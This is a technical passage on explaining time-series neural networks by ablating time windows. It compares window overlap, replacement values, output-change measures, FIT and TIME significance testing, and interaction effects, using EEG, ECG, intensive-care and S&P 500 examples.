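When windows lie end to end, a boundary can split an event so that neither window removes all of it. Overlapping the windows can prevent this. If each window is $L$ steps long and starts $s$ steps (the stride) after the previous one, a series of $T$ steps has $(T-L)/s + 1$ windows, provided they fit exactly. Any event of up to $L - s + 1$ steps then lies inside at least one window.

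*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) used windows of 50 steps with a stride of 25. The network read two-second stretches of 19-channel EEG, sampled 200 times per second, and classified people as healthy or as having major depression. The data came from 140 people, half of them patients. Each channel had 15 overlapping quarter-second windows, so one stretch of EEG required 286 runs of the network, compared with 153 for windows without overlap.

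They overlap the windows so that the scores change more gradually from one window to the next. They treat the length as a compromise, because a long window can hide where the relevant activity is, and a short one may barely disturb a pattern that extends over time. These reasons are sensible, but they would also support lengths other than 50 steps. Fifty steps is a quarter of a second, which covers two or three cycles of the brain's alpha waves and at most one cycle of its slow delta waves. If the network uses delta waves, as some of the study's other results suggest, much of each wave remains outside the window.

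The study reported one score per channel and none per time step. Šarčević and Frid found that the importance of particular moments varied between subjects and between training runs, with no consistent pattern. One would expect this from resting EEG, because the two-second stretches begin at arbitrary moments, so the 100th step of one has no special relation to the 100th step of another.

Overlapping windows also blur the result. Suffian, Mammone and colleagues (*EEGDecoder-x*, 2026) filled overlapping windows with the mean to explain a network that detects Alzheimer's and Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease, and the important moments they found were more densely spread than those found with gradients. Part of that density comes from the overlap, since a brief event changes the output for every window that contains it.

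Overlapping windows can also underweight the ends of the series. With ten-step windows and a stride of one, a value in the middle lies in ten windows, but the newest value lies in only one. Averaging over windows then gives the newest value a tenth of the weight of a middle value, which would badly distort the S&P 500 results, where the last three days mattered most. Captum avoids this by averaging for each time step first.

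### Fixed lengths and boundaries from the data

Putting window boundaries where the data change also helps keep events whole. *ShapeX* (2025) learns a set of short characteristic patterns, called shapelets, and uses the stretches of the series that match them as its windows. GRAIL, which removes several regions together, uses intervals specific to the subject area.

Some evidence suggests that looking for natural boundaries is often unnecessary. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) compared equal-length segments with seven algorithms that look for such boundaries, using five datasets and four classifiers. Equal-length segments did at least as well as the alternatives in most cases, and the number of segments mattered more than how the algorithm placed them. The study computed Shapley values,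 so the result may not fully apply to ablating one window at a time.

The main exception was a set of time series of star brightness, each 4,767 steps long, which some algorithms split into a mixture of very long and very short segments. Uneven windows are a problem because a longer window tends to have a larger effect simply by removing more of the input. Papadeas and colleagues divided each segment's score by its length before assigning it to the individual time steps. This improved the results most where the lengths were very uneven, and changed almost nothing where they were equal.

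### What each replacement removes and leaves

In the intensive-care table, the patient's heart rate is 99 at hour 3 and 113 at hour 6. The examples below show how different replacements might change the values at hours 4 and 5, assuming the average heart rate in the training data is 85. The noise, the other patient's values and the generated values are made up.

| Replacement | Hour 4 | Hour 5 | Largest jump from one hour to the next |
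| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 104 | 108 | 5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 113 |
| Training mean | 85 | 85 | 28 |
| Mean of hours 1 to 3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 17.7 |
| Random noise | 70 | 97 | 29 |
| Another patient's values | 71 | 74 | 39 |
| Straight line from hour 3 to hour 6 | 103.7 | 108.3 | 4.7 |
| Draw from a generative model | 106 | 107 | 7 |

**Zero** removes both the level and the shape of the ablated stretch, but its meaning depends on how the data are scaled. In raw data, a heart rate of zero means the patient's heart has stopped. Many analysts first rescale each feature by subtracting its training mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which makes zero the mean. Šarčević and Frid did this, so their zeros represent an average voltage.

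**The training mean** removes the patient's own level and any movement. Mujkanovic and colleagues distinguish a global mean, one number for the whole series, from a local mean, which averages all the training series separately at each time step. If every series is a heartbeat with its spike in the same place, the local mean is an average heartbeat, so it keeps the typical shape in the input, whereas a global mean would flatten it.

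Replacing values with the mean can also hide a feature's importance. If a patient's lactate equals the average, the replacement changes nothing, and lactate scores zero however heavily the network relies on it. The same replacement can therefore change predictions a lot for sick patients and barely at all for healthy ones. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports that the effect of a replacement may also depend on the classifier's biases.

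**The running mean of earlier values**, which Freeborough used for the S&P 500, keeps the series' level so far and removes the latest departure from it. It needs no training data, but it always lags behind a trend. In the table, it returns the heart rate to 95 while the patient is getting worse.

**Noise** removes the order of the values. Mujkanovic and colleagues match the noise's mean and variance to the data, so individual values are realistic. But noise also adds rapid fluctuations, which makes it a poor way to remove information when the network responds to irregularity. The score also varies between draws, so the analyst has to average several.

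**Values from another sample** are realistic inside the window and move naturally from step to step. They replace the patient's information with someone else's, so the score measures how the network tells the two patients apart. A donor who resembles the patient would make an important feature look useless. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore averaged over ten donors from each class. *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers* (2022) learns which donors work best for each class and time step.

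**A straight line** between the values on either side avoids jumps at the edges, which is why *ShapeX* and *CoLaX* (2026) use linear replacements. In this example, the line passes within half a beat per minute of both original values, so even a network that depends entirely on the rising heart rate would give nearly the same output. Straight lines work better when the window contains a whole peak or dip.

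The choice between zero and the mean may matter less than this list suggests. Papadeas and colleagues compared zeros with the local mean and found little difference in most cases. Where there was a clear difference, they judged the mean better overall. But their two measures of quality sometimes gave conflicting results. For one classifier on a dataset of hand movements, the mean scored better on one measure and zeros scored better on the other. Both measures also overwrite parts of the input, so their results depend on a replacement value too.

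### When the replacement looks like an event

An out-of-distribution input can make the network respond to the replacement itself. For example, in an ECG with 500 values per second, the window might begin partway down the T wave, the gentle bump after each heartbeat's main spike. If the signal is at 0.3 millivolts there and the replacement is zero, the signal drops 0.3 millivolts in one 2-millisecond step. The main spike, the steepest part of a real heartbeat, rises roughly 1 millivolt in 30 milliseconds, or 0.07 millivolts per step. The artificial drop is about four times as steep, so a network that detects beats by their steep slopes may count it as an extra beat.

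A flat replacement can also mislead. *A Fast and Generalizable Deep Neural Network* (Mishra, Adam and colleagues, 2026) describes the signs of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, as irregular intervals between beats and missing P waves, the small bumps before the main spikes. An analyst who flattens a P wave to remove evidence of a healthy rhythm therefore also adds evidence of fibrillation. The network's output may change a lot, and by more than it would if that stretch were simply unknown.

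Results in *xECGArch* (Goettling, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) help separate the two effects. The researchers trained two networks to detect atrial fibrillation in ten-second ECGs, then overwrote more and more randomly chosen values. Zeros raised the networks' error from the start, but straight lines between the remaining values didn't change it until the researchers had replaced about 70% of the ECG.

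Even then, the remaining values were only about 7 milliseconds apart on average, close enough to preserve most of the waveform. So the first few zeros can't have removed much information, and the early rise in error must have come mostly from the artificial spikes they created.

The replacement also changed which explanation method looked best. Goettling and colleagues overwrote the values that each method ranked highest and scored the method by how quickly the error rose. They tested two methods, deep Taylor decomposition and multiplying the input by its gradient, on the network that takes single heartbeats as input. With straight lines as the replacement, deep Taylor decomposition scored 0.55 and the gradient method scored 0.27. With zeros, they scored 0.21 and 0.53.

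One remedy is to train the model on data with gaps. Mishra and colleagues trained their network on ECGs with randomly blanked leads and simulated electrode dropouts, which made zeros a normal input for it, and its performance stayed stable when they later set leads to zero. This only helps an analyst who controls the training, and it can make some models less accurate. Papadeas and colleagues found in preliminary tests that adding noise during training lowered the accuracy of classifiers other than deep networks.

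### Drawing plausible replacements

The other remedy is to draw replacements that fit the rest of the series. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) tests two versions of this remedy against the random numbers that Suresh and colleagues used.

The simpler version, augmented feature occlusion, replaces a value with random draws from that feature's values in the data. This rules out a heart rate of 3, but a heart rate of 60 can still appear between readings of 99 and 113 because the draws ignore the time step and the other features.

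Their main method, Feature Importance in Time (FIT), draws from a second network, called a generator, which learns from the data how the series usually continues. FIT also turns the question around. It keeps the feature of interest at the newest time step, replaces all the others at that step, and measures how well the model's output survives. For a set of features $S$ at time $t$, the score is

$$I(x_S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|X_{0:t})\,\|\,p(y|X_{0:t-1},x_{S,t})\big).$$

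Here $p(y|X_{0:t})$ is the model's prediction from all the data up to time $t$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term measures how much the prediction changed when the newest readings arrived. The second measures how much of that change remains unexplained when the model has only the readings in $S$.

To compute the second term, FIT goes through these steps:

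1. The generator takes the series up to $t-1$ and produces a probability distribution for the next readings, including the correlations between features.
2. FIT fixes the features in $S$ at their actual values and adjusts the distribution for the others. If lactate and pH usually move in opposite directions, a high lactate reading makes low pH values more likely.
3. It draws several sets of values for the other features, runs the model on each and averages the predictions.

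Suppose the predicted probability that a patient will need a ventilator rises from 0.30 to 0.50 at hour 6. The first term is then 0.087. If the average prediction is 0.48 when FIT keeps only lactate, the second term is 0.001 and lactate scores 0.086. If the average prediction is 0.32 when FIT keeps only the heart rate, the second term is 0.069 and the heart rate scores 0.018. A score can be negative if a reading alone moves the prediction further from 0.50.

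Tonekaboni and colleagues tested the methods on three artificial datasets where they knew which cells were important. The numbers below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which are close to 1 when the important cells have the highest scores.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch-feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform random numbers | 0.894 | 0.023 | 0.031 |
| Augmented feature occlusion | 0.932 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
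| FIT | 0.866 | 0.171 | 0.159 |

In the spike data, the label changes when one particular feature jumps, and the simple methods did slightly better than FIT. In the other two datasets, a hidden state determines which feature the label depends on, and FIT did far better. That lead comes partly from how the test defines a correct answer. The test counts a cell as important only at the moment the state changes, which favors FIT because it scores changes in the prediction. A method that also credits the feature while the state lasts loses points, even though the label depends on that feature the whole time.

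The results on real intensive-care data were mixed. Tonekaboni and colleagues overwrote the 50 cells that each method ranked highest for each patient and measured the fall in the model's AUC. For a model that predicts death, the fall was 0.133 with FIT, 0.095 with uniform random numbers and 0.068 with augmented feature occlusion. For a model that predicts treatments, the falls were 0.050, 0.058 and 0.025, in the same order. Augmented feature occlusion, which draws realistic values for one feature at a time, did no better than random numbers for either model.

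FIT takes more work than simple ablation because someone has to train the generator and check that it works. It also takes more computation. With ten draws per cell, 28 measurements and 48 hourly steps, FIT needs 13,440 runs of the model for one patient, ten times as many as a fixed replacement. The generator predicts only one time step ahead, so FIT can't replace a longer window or detect a delayed effect without changes. WinIT, a later method, extends FIT to delayed effects.

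A good generator can also restore the information that the analyst meant to remove. Meng (2024), in *Advancing Explainability in Multivariate Time Series Classification through Generative Models*, trained a generator to fill masked intervals and compared a classifier's accuracy on the resulting series with its accuracy when the intervals were filled with zeros or noise. Meng treats higher accuracy as a sign that the filled-in series resemble the training data, but it could equally mean that the generator reconstructed the missing values from the rest of the series.

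In the example of the patient with two thermometers, the network uses only the first. If an analyst ablates it and a generator fills the gap from the second, the output barely changes and the first thermometer scores almost zero. FIT has the reverse problem and gives the second thermometer a high score, although the network ignores it. When FIT keeps only the second thermometer, the generator uses that reading to produce an accurate value for the first, so the prediction barely changes.

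## Measuring the change in output and averaging it

Relative output error compares a network's output after ablation with its original output, without using the true outcome. It therefore measures how much the network relies on a feature, which can differ from how much the feature helps it predict the outcome.

Suppose a network forecasts a price of 20, and ablating the trading volume changes the forecast to 18. The relative output error is 0.10, so the forecast depends on volume. If the price turns out to be 17, the original forecast was off by 3 and the ablated one by 1, so using volume made the forecast less accurate.

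### Reliance and usefulness

Other removal methods measure the loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is, such as its squared error. Covert and colleagues distinguish methods that use the loss on one prediction from those that use the average loss over a dataset. Calculating the loss requires knowing the outcome, but temporal ablation measures the output, so an analyst can apply it to a forecast on the day the network makes it.

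*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares measures by what a score of zero means. For reliance, zero means that the function never changes with feature $j$, so $f(x) = g(x_{-j})$ for every input $x$, where $x_{-j}$ is the input without that feature. For usefulness in the sense of LOCO, zero means that $R^*_{-j} = R^*$, where $R^*$ and $R^*_{-j}$ are the lowest average losses that models of a given type can reach with and without the feature. In the two-thermometer example, the first thermometer is relevant in the sense of reliance but not in the sense of usefulness. Raskutti and colleagues warn against benchmarking methods against each other unless they target the same kind of relevance.

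A relative output error of zero shows only that the network didn't react to one replacement value in the samples tested, which is weaker evidence than the paper's first definition requires.

Many researchers measure something in between, namely how much worse a trained network's predictions get when they remove a feature. Iacus, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)*, forecast monthly deaths in armed conflicts with a network that multiplies each feature by a learned number called a gate. They remove a feature by setting its gate to zero. Since they standardize the features first, this amounts to replacing the feature with its historical mean. The importance of feature $j$ is then

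$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{\mathrm{SE}_\tau^{(-j)} - \mathrm{SE}_\tau}{\mathrm{SE}_\tau},$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of forecast dates, and $\mathrm{SE}_\tau$ and $\mathrm{SE}_\tau^{(-j)}$ are the squared errors at date $\tau$ with and without the feature. A negative score means that the forecasts improved on average without it, which relative output error can't reveal.

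A common measure for classifiers is the percentage change in accuracy. In *Identifying EEG Biomarkers of Depression with Novel Explainable Deep Learning Architectures*, Ellis, Lapera Sancho and colleagues (2024) trained three types of network to distinguish 30 people with major depression from 28 healthy people. They set each of the 19 EEG channels to zero in turn, and repeated the training and the channel removal for 50 random splits of the data. In one type of network, removing the channel at the top of the head could cut accuracy by 25%. Removing any single channel hardly changed the accuracy of the other two types.

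This doesn't prove that their outputs stayed the same. If ablation lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.95 to 0.55, the classification is still correct, so accuracy doesn't change, but the relative output error is 0.42. Accuracy also has a floor, as in the heartbeat study. With two equally common classes, a network that starts at 80% can lose 37.5% of its accuracy before it falls to chance, while one that starts at 60% can lose only 17%. Percentage changes in accuracy therefore make weak networks look less dependent on their inputs.

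### When the denominator is close to zero

The absolute change in output is 0.05 in every row of this table:

| Original output | Ablated output | Change ÷ original output | Change ÷ size of original output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | −0.95 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column averages 1.28 because the output in the third row is near zero. Without that row, the average would be 0.035. Averaging the third column is also a problem, because the negative error in the last row cancels the positive one in the second row.

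Dividing by the output can't change the ranking of features and windows within a single sample, because the denominator is the same for all of them. But it is a problem when averaging over samples, because it gives the most weight to the samples with the smallest outputs.

This may have affected the S&P 500 study, whose algorithm divides by the raw forecast. The networks' inputs were detrended and rescaled, and Freeborough describes no step that converts the forecasts back to prices, but the test errors suggest that they were converted. If the index moves by about 1% on a typical day, it moves by roughly 2% over seven trading days, so an error of 1.8% is plausible for prices, and is also about what a network would get by repeating the latest price. Percentage errors on detrended values, which tend to cross zero, would almost certainly be much larger.

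However, the ablation algorithm takes the network's output directly, so it may not have used the same scale as the accuracy test. If the outputs were prices in the thousands, the denominator would hardly vary and wouldn't distort the results. If they were detrended values, a few forecasts near zero could dominate the results, and they wouldn't affect all lags equally. The first forecast involves an ablated day only at lag 0, and the third only at lags 0 to 2. A near-zero value in one of these would inflate only the newest days' scores, which could explain the finding that the three newest days matter most. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Freeborough's noise method found the same pattern with a measure that can't exceed 2.

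DynAttn's formula has a similar weakness, since most of the places and months in its data have no deaths. For example, if a month has no deaths and ablation raises the forecast from 0.01 to 0.5, the squared error rises from 0.0001 to 0.25, a relative change of 2,499. If another month has 150 deaths and ablation lowers the forecast from 100 to 50, the mistake is much more serious, but the relative change is only 3. The average over the two months is 1,251, almost all of it from an error of half a death. Dividing the total increase in squared error by the total original squared error would give 3.0. The formula is also undefined when the original forecast is exactly right.

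Iacus and colleagues interpret scores above 0.4 for Rwanda as a 40% increase in mean squared error, but an average of ratios doesn't support that reading. They also rescaled the plotted scores so that the largest for each country has an absolute value of 1. If the 0.4 comes from that plot, it means 40% of Rwanda's largest score.

Their second measure, elasticity, is the relative change in the forecast when a feature rises by 10%. Here they divide the change by $|\hat{y}| + \epsilon$, where $\hat{y}$ is the original forecast and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This prevents division by zero and keeps the sign correct, but the result depends on the size of $\epsilon$. For the output of 0.01 in the table, the error is still 4.5 with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and falls to 0.05 with $\epsilon = 1$.

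### Other ways to measure the change

The simplest alternative is the absolute change, $|f(x') - f(x)|$, where $x'$ is the altered input. It has no denominator, but a change of 10 points counts the same whether the index stands at 300 or 4,000.

Dividing the absolute change by the standard deviation of the network's outputs over the dataset lets us compare networks whose outputs have different units. Since the divisor is the same for every sample, no single output can inflate the average. The score depends on the dataset, so the same change gets a higher score in a calm year than in a volatile one.

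SMAPE, which Freeborough used for the noise and permutation methods, divides by the average size of the two outputs:

$$\frac{2\,|f(x') - f(x)|}{|f(x')| + |f(x)|}.$$

SMAPE's maximum of 2 limits the scores for changes near zero. The change from 0.01 to 0.06 scores 1.43 instead of 5, although that is still far more than the 0.005 for the change from 10 to 10.05. The drawback is that every change of sign scores exactly 2, even a trivial one from 0.01 to −0.01. SMAPE also scores equal rises and falls differently, giving 0.40 for a rise from 100 to 150 but 0.67 for a fall from 100 to 50.

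For classifiers, the output is usually a probability $p$, and the analyst can also measure the change in its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The three measures below treat the same change of one percentage point very differently:

| Probability | Absolute change | Relative change | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.70 |
| 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.01 | 2% | 0.04 |
| 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.70 |

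The relative change depends on which class the analyst reports. If a patient's probability of dying rises from 0.01 to 0.02, it doubles, but the probability of survival falls by only about 1%. The change in log-odds is the same size for both classes, but it exaggerates changes in predictions that were already nearly certain, and those changes rarely affect a decision. The absolute change in probability is easier to interpret but can miss a large effect on a rare outcome.

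### Averaging over windows

Suppose lactate matters only in the last of six hours, and ablating that hour gives a relative output error of 0.30. With one-hour windows, lactate's importance score is $0.30/6 = 0.05$. If ablating a longer window that includes the last hour gives the same error, the score is 0.10 with two-hour windows and 0.15 with three-hour windows. In general, when ablating one of $W$ windows gives an error of $e$ and ablating any other gives none, the score is $e/W$.

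Scores from different window lengths aren't comparable, both because of this dilution and because a longer gap can have a larger effect. Dilution also lowers the scores for long input sequences. If a network were given 184 days of input instead of 92 but ignored the added older days, every score would halve even though the network still used the same information.

The sum of the errors avoids dilution by irrelevant windows, and the maximum does too. They treat brief and steady influences differently:

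| Feature | Errors for hours 1 to 6 | Mean | Sum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lactate | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Heart rate | 0.10 in every hour | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

One decisive hour and six mildly useful ones can give the same mean or sum. The maximum differs between the two cases, but it depends on a single window, so one badly chosen replacement can determine it. It also tends to rise as the analyst tests more windows. The full profile over time keeps the value for each window, but that means six numbers per feature instead of one, or 92 in the S&P 500 study.

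Taking absolute values before averaging hides direction. Suppose a network outputs the rise in heart rate between the last two hours, which is $113 - 108 = 5$ for the patient in the intensive-care table. The replacement value is the training mean of 85:

| Ablated hours | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28 | +23 |
| 6 | −23 | −28 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | −5 |

The signed changes for the separate hours add up to −5, the change from ablating both, while their absolute values add up to 51. The opposite signs suggest that the network compares the two heart rates. An analyst who had only the absolute values would miss this and conclude that the network depends heavily on both. Each sign is relative to the replacement value, so a fall in output after ablation means that the output was higher with the actual reading than with the replacement.

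### Averaging over samples

Signed changes can cancel out between patients, just as they can between overlapping windows. Replacing lactate with the average may lower the predicted risk for patients with high lactate and raise it for those with low lactate. The signed average could then be close to zero even though the feature affects every patient's predicted risk. It is safer to average the absolute changes and report separately how often the output rose and fell.

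The order of the averaging also matters. Suppose six patients each have one decisive hour, different for each patient, and the error for that hour is always 0.60. Averaging the six profiles gives 0.10 at each of those hours, which looks like a steady influence. Taking each patient's maximum first and then averaging gives 0.60. Averaging by lag, as in the S&P 500 study, is safe only if a given lag plays the same role in every sample.

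The median can help distinguish a rare large effect from a common small one. An error of 0.60 in 5 patients out of 100 and an error of 0.03 in all 100 both give a mean of 0.03, but the median is 0 in the first case and 0.03 in the second.

### TIME: testing scores against chance

Relative output error is poorly suited to an ordinary significance test. A trained network normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same input, so even an error of 0.001 is a real effect of that replacement on that sample. The average of absolute changes is also above zero whenever the network reacts at all. Chance affects the results through the choice of samples, random replacements and the training of the network. Changes in loss, however, can be negative or positive, so testing whether their average is zero makes sense.

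Sood and Craven (2022), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, do this with a method called Temporal Importance Model Explanation (TIME). It works through these steps for each feature:

1. Replace the feature's whole time series in each sample with the series from another randomly chosen sample. The average increase in loss over all samples and several such shuffles is the feature's overall importance.
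2. Search for the window that accounts for most of this importance.
3. Shuffle only that window between samples and measure the increase in loss again.
4. Shuffle the time steps inside the window within each sample, to find out whether their order matters.

Step 2 searches for the longest stretches at the beginning and the end that each account for at most a share $(1-\gamma)/2$ of the overall importance, where the analyst chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 5%. If a feature covers 48 hours and shuffling all of it raises the loss by 0.100, the limit is a rise of 0.005. TIME first shuffles hours 1 to 24. If the loss rises by only 0.001, it tries hours 1 to 36. If that raises the loss by 0.020, it tries hours 1 to 30, and it continues this way until it finds the boundary. It then does the same from the other end. Halving the range each time takes about six tests instead of 48.

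A boundary that cuts through the important window joins one patient's early values to another's late values, which can inflate the loss. Sood and Craven expect the inflated loss to move the boundary back to where the window begins. They assume there is only one such window. If the model uses two separate stretches, TIME should return a single window that covers both and the gap between them.

For each test, TIME computes a p-value:

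$$\hat{p} = \frac{(\text{number of shuffles with a mean loss no higher than the original}) + 1}{(\text{number of shuffles}) + 1}.$$

If the loss is no higher than the original loss in 3 of 200 shuffles, $\hat{p} = 4/201 \approx 0.02$. TIME tests the window only if the whole feature is significant, and tests the order only if the window is significant too.

With dozens of features, some would pass the test by luck, so TIME uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. For $m$ tests and a limit of 10%, the procedure finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $0.1k/m$. The $k$ tests with the smallest p-values count as significant.

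### How TIME performed

Sood and Craven tested TIME on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 samples, ten features and 20 time steps. Only five features affected the true label. The other methods in this table reported the five features with the highest scores, so random guessing would find 50% of the relevant ones:

| Method | Replacement | Measures | Relevant features found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
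| TIME | Windows from other samples | Loss | 93.0% |
| Permutation | Single time steps from other samples | Loss | 83.6% |
| SAGE | Random draws | Loss | 80.6% |
| SAGE | Mean | Loss | 75.8% |
| SAGE | Zero | Loss | 65.6% |
| Feature occlusion | Zero | Output | 67.6% |
| Feature occlusion | Uniform random numbers | Output | 64.4% |

SAGE estimates Shapley values for the loss. On average, 3.7% of the features that TIME reported were irrelevant.

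The comparison between TIME and permutation is the most informative, because both measure loss and take replacements from other samples. When Sood and Craven limited TIME to the same number of time steps as the other methods, it still found 92.2%. So most of its advantage over permutation probably comes from shuffling whole windows.

The comparison with feature occlusion is less fair. In their preprint, Sood and Craven (2021) explain that they deliberately made the irrelevant features affect the models' outputs but not the true labels. For the models to be 90% accurate, as they were in the published tests, the irrelevant part of the output has to vary about a third as much as the relevant part. Some irrelevant features then change the output more than some relevant ones, so even a perfect measure of reliance would make mistakes on this test. Raskutti and colleagues warn about this mismatch.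 It can't explain the whole gap, though, because SAGE with zeros measures loss and did no better than occlusion with zeros.

Significance tests can miss relevant features when there are too many tests. Sood and Craven also tested each time step separately with permutation, and found only 32.6% of the relevant features. If they used 50 shuffles, as they did for TIME, the smallest possible p-value was $1/51 \approx 0.02$. With 200 time steps to test, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would report nothing unless at least 40 time steps reached that minimum. TIME tests only ten features at first, so it is enough for two to reach it.

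Sood and Craven then applied TIME to an LSTM that predicts whether patients will die in hospital from their first 48 hours in intensive care. Of 76 features, 31 were significant, and their windows were almost always near the end of the 48 hours. To check the result, they discarded everything outside these windows and trained a new LSTM. Its AUC was 0.835, compared with 0.838 for the original and an average of 0.801 for models trained on 31 randomly chosen features and windows.

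The check shows that the selected data are enough to predict death well, but the original LSTM may not have used them, because the new one could learn different patterns. The check also does little to distinguish the methods, since selecting data at random lowers the score by only 0.037. SAGE with means reached 0.840 and single-step permutation reached 0.837, both slightly better than TIME, but their selections were in 101 and 225 pieces, compared with 31 for TIME. TIME returns at most one piece per feature, which partly explains its lower count.

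TIME requires regularly spaced series of equal length, aligned in time. Shuffling can also create out-of-distribution inputs. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) points out that shuffling one of two nearly identical features can greatly increase the loss even though the feature adds almost no information, so a low p-value may only reflect how the model responds to out-of-distribution inputs. Sood and Craven acknowledge this problem and suggest shuffling correlated features together.

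### Testing a fixed replacement

A more recent test suits ablation with a fixed replacement value. *AICO* (Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn, 2025) replaces a feature with its training mean, calculates the change in loss for each sample, and counts the samples whose loss increased. If the feature doesn't help, the loss should increase for no more than about half of them. Out of 200 independent samples, 120 or more would then have a higher loss by chance only about 0.3% of the time.

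In an experiment with 12 relevant and 7 irrelevant features, this method found every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones in all ten runs, but the test sets had 500,000 samples. Giesecke and colleagues estimate that detecting a weak effect takes around 10,000 samples, and the S&P 500 study had 200 forecasts. Their importance score is the median change, which is robust to extreme values but insensitive to rare effects. A feature that matters only for the 5 patients in 100 who are in shock would probably fail the test.

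The test also assumes the samples are independent. Consecutive forecasts in the S&P 500 study share 91 of their 92 days of input, so 120 forecasts that got worse would be much weaker evidence than worse predictions for 120 different patients. Giesecke and colleagues extended the test to data that follow many units over time, but a stock index is a single unit.

*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (2026) uses the bootstrap to judge ablation effects in a currency forecast. The bootstrap draws repeated samples from the measured changes in performance and uses the spread of their averages as a confidence interval. If the sampling treats neighboring periods as independent, the interval will usually be too narrow. Sampling blocks of consecutive periods can correct this, but it requires a long series. The S&P 500 test data cover 299 days, enough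 for only three 92-day input sequences that don't overlap.

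## Why ablating one time region at a time misses interactions

Temporal ablation removes only one window at a time, so it can miss part of a feature's influence when the effect of one window depends on another. In the earlier example where the output is a patient's highest lactate reading of the last three hours, ablating hour 5 gives a relative output error of 0 and ablating hour 6 gives 0.15. Ablating both leaves the reading of 2.6 from hour 4 as the highest, for an error of 0.33, which is more than twice the sum of the separate errors.

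The difference is called an interaction. If $D$ is the relative output error after ablating one or more regions, the interaction of two regions is

$$I = D(\text{both}) - D(\text{first}) - D(\text{second}).$$

For hours 5 and 6, $I = 0.33 - 0 - 0.15 = 0.18$.

### Redundancy and joint need

Suppose a feature has three windows with values $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, all equal to 1, and the replacement value is 0. Each of the following four models outputs 20 for this sample:

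| Model | Ablate $c_1$ | Ablate $c_2$ | Ablate $c_3$ | Ablate $c_1$ and $c_3$ | Importance score | $I$ for $c_1$ and $c_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $20$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $10 + 10\max(c_1, c_3)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| $10c_1 + 10c_3$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| $10 + 10c_1c_3$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.5 |

In the second model, either window alone is enough to keep the output at 20, so ablating them separately changes nothing. The feature's score is 0, the same as in the first model, which ignores the feature. An analyst who trusted that score and stopped collecting the feature would remove both windows and cut the output in half.

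In the fourth model, the output depends on both windows together. Ablating either one removes the whole product, so the two separate errors add up to 1.0, even though ablating both windows at once gives an error of only 0.5. The single ablations give the same results as for the third model, where the windows contribute independently, so only the joint ablation distinguishes the two models.

The sign of $I$ depends on the replacement value as well as the model. If the replacement value were 2 instead of 0, ablating either or both windows of the second model would raise the output to 30. All three errors would be 0.5, so $I$ would be −0.5. In the fourth model, ablating one window would raise the output to 30 and ablating both would raise it to 50, making $I$ +0.5. Both signs are the opposite of those with a replacement value of 0, so a positive $I$ does not by itself show that the windows are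 redundant.

### When the effects add up

Single ablations are enough if the model is additive across windows, which means that

$$f(x) = g_0 + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_W(x_W),$$

where $x_k$ is the content of window $k$ and each $g_k$ can be any function. Ablating window $k$ changes only the term $g_k$, by the same amount whatever the other windows contain. The signed change from ablating several windows is therefore the sum of their separate signed changes. The terms may also depend on other features, since those stay fixed while the analyst ablates this one.

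Whether a model is additive can depend on window length. The highest lactate reading from hours 4 to 6 is not additive across one-hour windows, but with three-hour windows a single $g_k$ can compute it.

This gives a cheap check. For each feature, the analyst runs the network once more with all the feature's windows ablated, and compares the change in output with the sum of the separate changes. If the separate changes all have the same sign, the same comparison works for relative output errors:

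$$W \times \text{score}(j) = D(\text{all of feature } j).$$

For the redundant model above, the left side is 0 and the right side is 0.5. For the model that needs both windows, the left side is 1.0 and the right side is again 0.5. The check takes one extra run per feature, so the intensive-care table needs 22 runs instead of 19, and an input sequence from the S&P 500 study needs 559 instead of 553.

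This equality can fail even in a linear model when the changes have opposite signs. In the example where the output is the rise in heart rate between hours 5 and 6, ablating each hour separately gives relative output errors of 4.6 and 5.6, but ablating both gives only 1.0. This makes $I = -9.2$, although the model only subtracts one value from another. The signed changes do add up, so it is safer to use them for the check.

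Cancellation is also a problem for Freeborough's argument that the error for a longer stretch follows from the errors for its individual days, because the algorithm stores absolute errors. In the plain RNN, the integrated gradients scores alternated between positive and negative, so the effects of neighboring days may partly cancel. The sum of their absolute errors would then overstate the effect of ablating them together, even if the network were additive.

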